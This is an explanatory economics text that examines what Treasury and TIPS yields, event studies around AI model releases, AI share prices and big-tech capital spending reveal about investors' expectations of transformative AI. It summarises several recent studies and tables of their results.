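Economists can't fully explain the recent rise in real rates, which makes it harder to say how much of it comes from AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four models to estimate the natural rate from the prices of US inflation-linked bonds (TIPS). The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. On average, the estimates rose by 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

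Public debt is an obvious possible cause of the rise. Over this period, official projections of US federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP, and a government that borrows more has to attract more savings. The researchers added up the changes in the natural rate during three-day windows around 52 pieces of budget news, such as cost estimates and surprise deals in Congress. These windows accounted for only 0.23 points, about a fifth of the rise. The method would miss any effect that built up gradually outside these windows.

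They did the same for Federal Reserve meetings. Before the pandemic, the days around those meetings accounted for nearly all of the long decline in interest rates. Since 2020, neither those days nor the days around AI releases have accounted for any of the rise.

Other possible causes of the rise in interest rates are global. Asian exporters and oil producers may be holding fewer Western assets, and the move to low-carbon energy requires a lot of investment. But ageing populations probably still pull rates down, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

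TIPS yields also include compensation for the risk of holding a long bond and for the difficulty of selling it quickly. Economists can try to remove both with models, but the four estimates of the natural rate still differ by about one percentage point. Over thirty years, a one-point difference is as large as the effect of a 26% chance of transformative AI.

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting transformative growth. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, competing with other borrowers for the same savings. Halperin thinks this is probably already pushing rates up. If yields keep rising, a forecaster will need to separate the effect of current construction from that of expectations about the 2040s.

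Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, expects AI to allow lower rates. The Fed strongly influences real rates over the next few years but has much less influence over thirty years, because wages and prices have time to adjust. This is one reason to look at the longest bonds.

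### New goods and relative wealth

One objection is that extra money may not become less useful as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods or new goods that nobody could buy before. If AI produces a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to a person's life, people may want to save for it even though they expect to be much richer. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility. They cite work by Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar just as valuable however much consumption grows, in which case a boom wouldn't raise interest rates.

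Similarly, if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, their reasons for saving don't change when everyone becomes ten times as rich, because nobody has moved ahead of anyone else.

Both objections make low yields weaker evidence against a boom. But their extreme versions seem unlikely, since people also value housing, food and free time for their own sake. Neither objection applies to extinction, so low yields would still be evidence that investors don't expect it.

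### Caution and fears of stagnation

Uncertainty about AI may lead people to save more as a precaution, which would lower interest rates. In the bond example, the average of the yields with and without the boom is 12.3%, but a 50% chance of the boom gives a yield of only 5.3%. Uncertainty accounts for the seven-point difference. It doesn't push the yield below 3%, because the worst outcome in the example is ordinary growth.

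Adding a worse outcome can do that. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the boom and a 20% chance that growth stops completely after year 10. The two effects cancel, and the bond yields 3%, as if investors expected nothing unusual. The stagnation could come from something unrelated to AI, such as a falling population or a shortage of new ideas.

In the original post, Chow and colleagues tested the effect of a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053. It reduced the predicted rise in the real rate from about 3 percentage points to 2.1. The reduction is smaller than it would be with a 10% chance of transformative AI, because Cotra's probabilities are much higher than that. The possibility of stagnation therefore doesn't explain how yields could be low if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, but it does make low yields compatible with investors taking a smaller chance of that seriously.

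The formula also treats extinction differently from a disaster that people survive. If AI caused a long depression, survivors would badly need their savings, so the prospect of one would raise the price of safe bonds and lower their yields. Rising fears about AI could therefore raise or lower yields, depending on whether people feared extinction or a disaster they would survive.

### Who gets the gains

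The bond example assumes that everyone shares in the boom, but in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. Suppose an office worker sees a 10% chance that AI will halve their income in ten years, with no growth after that. With the same impatience and risk aversion as before, this worker would accept a yield of 2.4%, while an investor with a 10% chance of joining the boom would want 3.35%.

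The yield then depends on whose saving matters most. The forum post says that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so the people who expect to become very rich would dominate. But the 2023 paper also discusses a model in which people can't borrow freely and the person who most wants to save sets the interest rate. If AI threatens many people's incomes, that person could well be the office worker.

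A paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University shows how large this effect might be. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in the model falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return that investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in models of this kind shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

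BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), from the bank that serves the world's central banks, finds that AI raises the natural rate or leaves it unchanged in most scenarios. But if displaced workers can no longer afford what AI produces, firms eventually stop investing in more automation. In that case, the natural rate rises at first but later falls below where it started.

These models are the most serious challenge to the argument, because in them a boom can coincide with low interest rates. However, this requires most of the gains to go to a fairly small group. Chow and colleagues doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without widespread benefits. Governments could also tax the owners and share the gains, which would bring the result closer to the original prediction.

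### Saving to own part of the AI economy

Another objection is that people who expect AI to replace workers might save more, to own a share of the AI economy before their wages disappear. More saving would normally lower interest rates, but *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), an earlier paper by the same economist, found that rates would rise instead.

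In that model, people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control afterwards. Capital therefore earns its owner income now and a larger share of AI later. People will hold capital even when it earns little, but they will lend money only if the interest makes up for both benefits. If control of AI is divided in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without competition for control of AI.

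Real interest rates are far lower than that. If the model is right, hardly any investors are preparing for such a contest, which would strengthen Chow and colleagues' conclusion. But the result depends on a rule for dividing AI labour that nobody can check in advance. Maresca has published one model in which expecting transformative AI raises interest rates several times over and another in which it cuts them to near zero. Economists have to decide which model is closer to the truth before they can infer investors' beliefs from interest rates.

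### Whether a trader who is right can profit

Even if the formula is correct, yields reflect only what investors believe. The argument for trusting those beliefs is that traders can profit from mistakes. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in real rates would reduce the value of privately held US government bonds by about $2 trillion, roughly half of it in bonds with maturities over ten years. A trader who expected the rise could borrow such bonds, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price. If enough traders did this, bond prices would fall until they reflected the traders' forecast.

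The post cites past cases as evidence that markets use information well. Investors seem to have worked out which company was responsible for the 1986 *Challenger* disaster before any official finding, and the share price of lithium producers rose by 461% after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the use of lithium was secret. These cases show that investors can be very good at spotting facts about particular companies, but they are weak evidence that investors can forecast the economy of the 2040s. The post lists tests of markets' long-range forecasts among the work still to be done.

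A trader also has to be able to hold the position until other investors agree. If the yield on the thirty-year bond first fell by one percentage point, its price would rise by 35%. A trader who had borrowed heavily might have to close the position at a loss years before being proved right. Traders who manage other people's money could lose their clients even sooner.

AI might also arrive too suddenly for bond prices to adjust first. If it caused extinction overnight, a trader who had forecast it correctly would earn nothing. Chow and colleagues reply that the objection requires both an extremely fast takeoff and investors who notice nothing beforehand. In most scenarios there would be warning signs, and the trader would profit when other investors noticed them, while money was still useful.

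Some people could benefit from borrowing even if the market never corrected itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise their income will stay the same. If they borrow $10 at no interest, they expect to repay $5 on average. The post suggests that philanthropists with such views should borrow now and spend the money on AI safety. Few people can borrow for thirty years at the US government's rate, so such borrowing is unlikely to move yields much.

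Anyone who bet against long-term bonds when the post appeared would probably have done well so far. At the quoted rates, a thirty-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment, bought at the end of 2022, would have lost about 23% of its real value by the end of March 2026. But Christensen and Rudebusch found no sign that AI news caused the rise in rates, so, as with Brynjolfsson's productivity bet, someone could be winning the bet without having been right about AI.

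## Testing how bond markets react to AI news

The level of interest rates says little about AI because nobody knows what rates would be without it. An event study gets around this by looking at changes. If investors learn something about AI and nothing else important happens at the same time, the yield just before the news shows roughly what it would have been without the news. The method has four steps:

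1. Choose dates on which investors learned something about AI, such as the releases of new models.
2. Choose a window around each date, for example from 15 trading days before it to 15 after.
3. Measure how much the yield changed over each window and take the average.
4. Repeat the calculation for thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates, to see how often chance alone gives an average that large.

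Suppose the ten-year yield is 4.30% at the start of a window and 4.20% at the end. That fall of 0.1 percentage points means little on its own, because yields often move that much in a few days. An average fall of 0.1 points over 30 windows is stronger evidence of a reaction, particularly if only one in fifty random sets of dates gives a larger average fall.

Economists prefer government bonds for this test because the bonds' payments don't depend on how well AI companies do. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they now value future money more, and economists can't tell which from the price alone.

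The length of the window is a compromise. A one-day window excludes most other news, but information about AI models often gets out early. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Investors can also be slow to react. Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025, and commentators blamed a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier. A window of several weeks captures such delays, but it also includes inflation figures, Federal Reserve meetings and bank failures, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Unrelated news tends to cancel out over hundreds of releases, but there have been only a few dozen.

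### Thirty release dates

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi wrote the main study of this kind. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after the release.

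The fall in yields is the opposite of what standard theory predicts if AI releases make investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. Some summaries get the direction of prices wrong. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* says that bond prices fell, but they rose because yields fell. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the yield raises the price of a thirty-year bond with a single payment by about 3%.

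Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. This separates the releases' effects properly only if those effects are all similar.

They then checked in two main ways whether the fall could be due to chance. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. For the ten-year Treasury bond and a window of 30 trading days on either side of each date, about 2% of the random sets gave a larger fall. An equally unusual rise would also have counted as a finding, so this share is doubled to give a *p*-value of 0.04. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, and economists usually look for one below 0.05.

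Release dates aren't random, since one laboratory may rush a release in response to another's. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real release dates and shifting the whole yield series backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs data from long after each release, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

The economists also tried removing every combination of one, two or three dates. They controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Fed meetings, inflation reports and bond auctions. For the releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress, yields still fell in all these checks. But removing some combinations of two or three dates made the fall statistically insignificant.

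That weakness matters because three of the 30 releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023. Ten-year yields fell by about a percentage point in the last ten weeks of that year, mainly because investors began to expect the Fed to cut rates. The permutation test partly allows for this, since random dates from the same year sometimes capture part of the fall too. But it can't rule out that a few releases happened to come when yields were falling for other reasons.

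### How the result changed between versions

The September 2025 version of the paper used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, windows of 15 trading days on either side, and the median change in yields instead of a regression. It included DeepSeek, which the newer main sample leaves out. Its evidence was weaker, with a *p*-value of 0.04 for thirty-year Treasury bonds but 0.15 for ten-year ones, and yields fell more around the 2023 releases than around the 2024 ones.

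Andrews and Farboodi originally expected that if investors took transformative AI seriously, yields would make unusually large moves around releases, some up and some down. The moves were no larger than usual, but they tended to be downward. That result could still be true, but a researcher who would have reported either pattern had two chances of finding one by luck, and the *p*-value for the downward pattern doesn't allow for that.

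The later releases therefore provide a partly fresh test. In the 2026 version, yields also fell around the nine 2025 releases that forecasters took as good news, although nine releases are too few to support a firm conclusion on their own.

### Good and bad news about AI progress

A new model can disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question to sort releases into good and bad news. The question asks when a general AI system will first be announced. To qualify, one system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median forecast date moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. This gave 17 good-news releases and 13 bad-news ones.

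The next table shows the *p*-values, adjusted for the fact that the economists tested many bonds at once.

| Releases and test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

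The evidence for all 30 releases together is modest. If we also allow for the choice between two windows by doubling the smaller *p*-value in each row, neither test is significant at the 0.05 level for the full set. For good news, the permutation test is still significant (*p* = 0.014), and the time-shift test is just above the threshold (*p* = 0.06).

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is whether yields fell further when forecasters brought the date forward by more. For twenty-year Treasury bonds, the rank correlation between the two is 0.59 with the shorter window, which is very unlikely to be chance, but only 0.17 with the longer window, which could easily be chance.

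Yields didn't rise after bad AI news, as they should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't actually bad. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases, and still rose by 0.5 around the "bad" ones. Investors may therefore have seen even the disappointing models as progress. This evidence is weak because the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and hardly moved after that, so nearly all the difference between the two averages comes from a few early releases.

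### Converting the fall into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model like the one in the previous section to study which investor beliefs might explain the fall. They looked at the annual real interest rate that bond prices imply for the period ten to twenty years ahead. On average, this rate fell by 0.098 percentage points more around releases than around ordinary dates.

With risk aversion of 2, a change in expected growth moves the interest rate by twice as much. The fall could therefore mean that each release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year. Or it could mean that each release lowered the annual probability they assign to either extinction or an abundance so complete that money no longer matters by 0.098 points. A mixture of the two changes would also fit.

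Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would lower yields too, but it should lower them more for distant years, because small differences in growth compound. The data do not show larger declines for distant years. A lower chance of extreme outcomes is also unlikely to be the full explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after such an outcome, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones around releases, which would make sense if investors expected less inflation.

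The conversion becomes hard to believe when we add up the releases. Thirty of them would have cut either expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, most of the usual 2%, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. That probability would have had to start at 2.93% or more, unless other news kept raising it between releases. Adding 1% for impatience gives a real interest rate of at least 3.9% before counting any growth, compared with an actual thirty-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

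Yields also rose over the period as a whole. The bond manager PIMCO added up the changes on 43 model-release days since January 2023, using the real interest rate that markets imply for the five years starting five years ahead. The rate fell by about one percentage point over those days and rose by about two over all the others. (PIMCO sells bond funds, and it takes the result as a reason to be optimistic about bonds.)

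Some of the news on the other days was also about AI. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt that year, and that analysts partly blamed their spending for the highest thirty-year yields since 2007. An event study of model releases mostly captures news about what AI can do. It leaves out data-centre announcements, which show how much companies want to borrow and could push yields in the opposite direction.

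### Safer government debt

Andrews and Farboodi consider their simple model's assumptions implausible and discuss several other explanations. One is that good news about AI makes the US government more likely to be able to pay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) base this argument on official budget estimates in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. Faster growth would raise revenue much more than spending, leaving most of the extra revenue available to repay bondholders.

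They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points. These estimates already include the effect of faster growth raising real interest rates, which removes about half of the gain.

In their data, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points around the average release. They estimate that this would happen if each release raised expected growth by about 0.013 points a year, or 0.2 points over the 17 releases they considered. This rise is much more believable than the collapse in growth that the simple model implies.

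Other prices give this explanation mixed support. If the government had become less likely to default, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price mostly moved as it did around random dates. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened after good news, unless companies became safer too, but it didn't widen. However, Kung, Lustig and Paron expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation and a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for longer. PIMCO estimates that a smaller term premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields on release days. Lower expected inflation can't explain the rest on its own, because yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

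The argument also depends on Congress not giving the extra revenue away. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

### More saving by the wealthy

AI might lower interest rates by making rich people richer, because they save much of what they gain. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy where AI does work that people used to be paid for, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share as their wealth grows. Unlike the simple model, this explanation doesn't require anyone to expect slower growth. Workers' wages also rise in Caballero's model.

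In the July 2026 revision, interest rates *rise* during the investment boom, because firms' demand for money to build AI capital grows faster than the owners' savings. Rates fall below their old level only in the long run, and only if firms install enough capital before share prices come back down. We would therefore expect good news about AI to raise yields on short bonds and lower them on long ones. But among inflation-linked bonds, good-news releases lowered yields at every maturity, with the largest fall in the shortest bonds.

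### Gains that miss bondholders

In Maresca's 2026 model from the previous section, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds miss out on the gains from AI. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, AI lowers yields at all maturities in this model, which fits the event study better than Caballero's long-run effect does. But the abstract also describes the effect as muted, which would fit a single fall of 0.1 points but not thirty such falls in three years.

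PIMCO suggests a related explanation, that households save more because they worry about losing their jobs. The simple model showed no sign of greater uncertainty about the whole economy, but workers can become less sure about their own incomes even when everyone agrees about GDP. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the earlier results could fit either job losses or gains that go mostly to entrepreneurs, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either. People who fear AI might also buy shares in AI companies as insurance, as in Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

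Evidence on who buys the bonds would help to choose between these explanations. If households in jobs exposed to AI moved money into safe assets after releases, that would support the idea that they were saving as a precaution. If wealthy shareholders did most of the buying, that would favor the extra-saving explanation. Total trading in Treasury bonds doesn't change noticeably around releases, and wouldn't show who was buying even if it did.

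### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning people can use them only through the company that made them. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

| | Closed models | Open models |
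|---|---|---|
| Change in thirty-year Treasury yield (points) | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| *p*-value | 0.01 or less | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Change in thirty-year inflation-linked yield (points) | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 |
| *p*-value | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.19 |

Taken together, the releases had almost no effect on yields. The rise after open releases is the less certain half of the finding, because in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between the two groups was more robust.

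Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China, but neither fact explained the difference. Metaculus forecasts of AI's arrival also moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If investors were only reacting to faster progress, yields should have moved in the same direction around both.

Investors may care about who will profit. Closed models could concentrate the gains among a few owners who save a lot, while open models could spread them and lead many more firms to borrow and invest. That would favour the explanations based on saving and inequality. It is harder to see why an open model would make US government debt riskier. The contrast could also be a coincidence, because the two kinds of model came out on different dates, when other events may have moved yields.

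Björkegren also found no clear difference in how yields moved between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. This weakens the evidence that yields fall around good news, although the two studies used different sets of models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the evidence was weaker.

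### What the reaction says about dates

Marginal Revolution answered the title question of the 2025 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude nearly the reverse. They argue that investors take the possibility seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection with it. If the falls are real and AI caused them, it is fair to conclude that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, but not that they expect an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The budget explanation needs only about a hundredth of a percentage point of extra annual growth per release.

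A reaction also shows only how investors' beliefs changed, not what those beliefs are. Suppose a thirty-year bond would be worth nothing after an extreme outcome, and its yield falls by 0.1 percentage points because investors now consider that outcome less likely. The same fall in yield is consistent with their estimate of its probability within thirty years dropping from 10% to 7.3% or from 50% to 48.5%.

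Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't tell which way investors' expectations moved. The same fall in yields could mean that investors expect less growth, more growth with safer government debt, or more growth that goes mainly to other people. Investors who come to expect AGI in 2032 instead of 2040 could push yields up or down.

Comparing bonds of different maturities could in principle help show when investors expect transformative AI. If investors moved the expected start of a boom from 2045 to 2035, interest rates for the years in between should change most, and two-year yields should hardly move. The observed pattern doesn't point to any particular decade. Farboodi told MIT Sloan in 2025 that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested investors expected AI's effects in a few years. But in the newer data on inflation-linked bonds, two-year yields fell clearly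 after good-news releases. Those yields depend mostly on what investors expect the Fed to do soon. AI news may have made investors expect lower interest rates soon, or they may have been reacting to unrelated news about the Fed. Neither explanation would show when they expect transformative AI.

Models released since December 2025 offer a cleaner test because they weren't in the data that suggested the pattern. Before looking at the yields, a researcher could fix the list of laboratories, the window, and separate predictions for the direction of yields around open and closed releases. If yields kept falling around closed releases and rising around open ones, the pattern would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

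## Reading share prices, company spending and investment research

Shares in AI companies depend on AI much more directly than government bonds do, but a high share price can reflect several beliefs, most of which aren't forecasts of faster economic growth.

If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate for ever, its share price is:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth of dividends)

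The required return, also called the discount rate, is what investors insist on earning for tying up their money and taking a risk. If the required return is 8% and dividends grow by 4% a year, a share costs 25 times its dividend. If investors come to expect growth of 5%, the price rises to 33 times the dividend. It rises by the same amount if they still expect 4% growth but will accept a return of 7%.

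Near-term profit expectations explain only part of the rise in AI shares in 2025. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the average share in its group of AI infrastructure companies returned 44% that year up to mid-December. Analysts' forecasts of those companies' earnings two years ahead rose by only 9%, so investors were paying about a third more for each dollar of expected earnings. They may have expected faster growth later or accepted a lower return. They may also have hoped to resell the shares at a higher price, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) includes among the reasons for high prices.

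Higher profits can also come at the expense of other firms. In 2026 investors sold shares in software, accounting and legal companies because they feared that AI would take those companies' business. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that most people had expected AI to make such companies more valuable by raising productivity and cutting staff costs. If an AI company gains $100 billion in value and software companies lose the same amount because investors expect it to take their customers, investors haven't forecast any extra output.

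### From a share price to a profit forecast

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, or $261 billion at an annual rate. To find the profit growth that a given price requires, suppose the company pays shareholders 2% of its value each year and its shares will trade at 20 times annual profit in ten years. If investors require a return of 10%, the company's value has to grow by the other 8% a year:

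profit needed in ten years = value today × 1.08^10 / 20

The table uses two round figures for the company's value, neither of which is Nvidia's actual market value.

| Value today | Required return | Profit needed in ten years | Profit growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 7% | $0.41 trillion | 4.5% |
| $5 trillion | 10% | $0.54 trillion | 7.5% |
| $10 trillion | 7% | $0.81 trillion | 12.0% |
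| $10 trillion | 10% | $1.08 trillion | 15.2% |

Even the growth rate in the last row would be a sharp slowdown for Nvidia, whose profit grew 105% over the past year. If the shares traded at 15 times profit instead of 20 times in ten years, each growth rate would be about three percentage points higher.

None of these rows is a forecast for the whole economy. In the last one, Nvidia's annual profit rises by about $820 billion, which would be less than 2% of US GDP in 2036 if GDP grows by 4% a year before subtracting inflation. Much of the increase wouldn't be extra American output, since Nvidia sells chips around the world and its profit comes out of its customers' budgets. AI shares could also do badly during an economic boom if competition pushed the price of AI down to what it costs to run, because customers would then keep nearly all the gains.

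Across the whole stock market, gains that one listed company makes at another's expense cancel out. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) studied the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2026 its dividends were 1.06% of its price. Investors could earn a real return of 2.7% on thirty-year TIPS, and Wachter and Wachter assumed that investors wanted about five percentage points more for the risk of holding shares, a total real return of roughly 8%. By the formula, dividends must then grow by about 7% a year after inflation, for ever.

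That would be extraordinary, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed five points. If investors want only three, the implied growth is 4.6%. Share buybacks also make dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If companies spend 1.5% of their market value on net buybacks each year, the 7% becomes about 5.5% for total payouts. The formula has failed before. In early 2000 the dividend yield was about as low and long-term real interest rates were above 4%, so it implied growth of about 8%. The S&P 500 then lost nearly half its value in less than three years.

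### Buying AI shares as insurance

People may also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studies a household that could lose much of its income in a "negative singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity that displaces workers. In the main example, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen assumes a risk aversion of 4, which makes an extra dollar worth 3.2 times as much to the household as before (1 ÷ 0.75^4).

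In the same event, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. Like fire insurance, AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so the household will pay extra for them.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Price of AI shares per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares per dollar of dividends |
|---|---|---|
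| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

With a 1% annual chance of a singularity, or 26% over thirty years, AI shares in the model cost twice as much as other shares. Most of that gap comes from the value of AI shares as insurance. If an extra dollar were worth the same to the household before and after the singularity, AI shares would cost about $11.80 and other shares about $9.70, a difference of only 22%.

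The household can't insure itself fully, because much of the gain goes to founders' stakes, private companies and firms that don't exist yet. The risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, since nobody would be alive to collect. If a fifth of singularities caused extinction, the price of AI shares in the last row would fall to $20.50.

Chen's model shows that fear *could* raise AI share prices, but there is no direct evidence yet that it has. One test would be whether people whose jobs are exposed to AI buy more AI shares than similar people in safer jobs. (The paper is also an experiment in automated research. AI agents wrote nearly all of it from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface warns that one of its results, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as stated.)

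### What companies are spending

A company can't get out of a data centre it has built as easily as an investor can sell a share. Sarma and colleagues at RAND accordingly count capital spending among the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, calling it "informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

Those bets are now very large. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The next table, in billions of dollars, combines his record of the companies' spending plans with the 2025 figures that Wachter and Wachter took from company filings.

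| | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 360 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Microsoft's 2025 figure is for the year to June, which makes its increase look somewhat larger than it was. The totals also include ordinary spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. Some plans extend well beyond 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

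Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and that companies want a 15% return on it. To justify this spending, each dollar of equipment must then bring in about 40 cents a year after running costs. For $730 billion of equipment, that is $292 billion a year, or about 0.9% of US GDP. The companies can meet this target with AI that is very useful but nowhere near transformative. They also have to meet it soon, because most of the equipment will be obsolete by the early 2030s. We can therefore infer from their spending what they expect over the next few years, but very little about what they expect in the 2040s.

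### Inferring productivity from investment

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to estimate companies' beliefs about how productive AI has become. In their model, companies buy equipment until the last dollar spent earns only the required return, so if AI becomes twice as productive, they want twice as much equipment.

The calculation covers the four companies above and Oracle. Together they spent $155 billion in 2022, which Wachter and Wachter treat as just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out. The companies must then have started with $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If the companies raise their stock of equipment to a new level *K* in the first year and replace what wears out in the next three, then:

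(*K* − 0.75 × 620) + (3 × 0.25 × *K*) = 2,452

This gives *K* = $1,667 billion, about 2.7 times the original stock. The companies are behaving as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. Because the AI sector started at only about 3% of the economy, that increase adds just over 5% to GDP.

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

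| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Gain in GDP from AI | Gain per year over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.6% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 6.8% |

The last column compounds the growth, whereas the paper divides each total by seven, which gives 8.3% a year in the top scenario. The average gain across the scenarios is about 26%, far more than most economists expect from AI by 2030. In the model, each year after 2030 has a 4% chance of another jump, a figure chosen to match the 7% growth implied by share prices. Expected growth in the very long run is then also about 7%, though this is very uncertain.

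Only the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty, and the later growth depends on the dividend formula. The spending itself supports an extra 0.8% a year, which is about ten times Acemoglu's task-based estimate but close to Aghion and Bunel's.

The result of 2.7 does not depend much on its least certain input, the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect the companies to spend in 2027. If spending stayed at the $755 billion they had forecast for 2026, the result would be 2.4. A more serious problem is that companies might spend more for reasons other than higher productivity. Chips and memory may cost more, lenders may accept lower returns, or executives may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the spending on fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s.

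### Spending for fear of falling behind

Companies might also overspend as a group even if each one is acting sensibly. Suppose one company will win a market worth $600 billion, and a single $100 billion system could serve all of it. If five companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning, that chance is worth $120 billion, so each would spend $100 billion on a system. Together they would spend $500 billion, five times the cost of serving the market.

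An established company may have an even stronger reason to spend. If its existing business is worth $2 trillion and staying out of AI would create a 10% chance of losing it, the company can justify spending up to $200 billion to remove that risk, even if AI adds nothing to its profits. Its spending then depends on how much it could lose, so outsiders would be wrong to read it as a forecast of economic growth.

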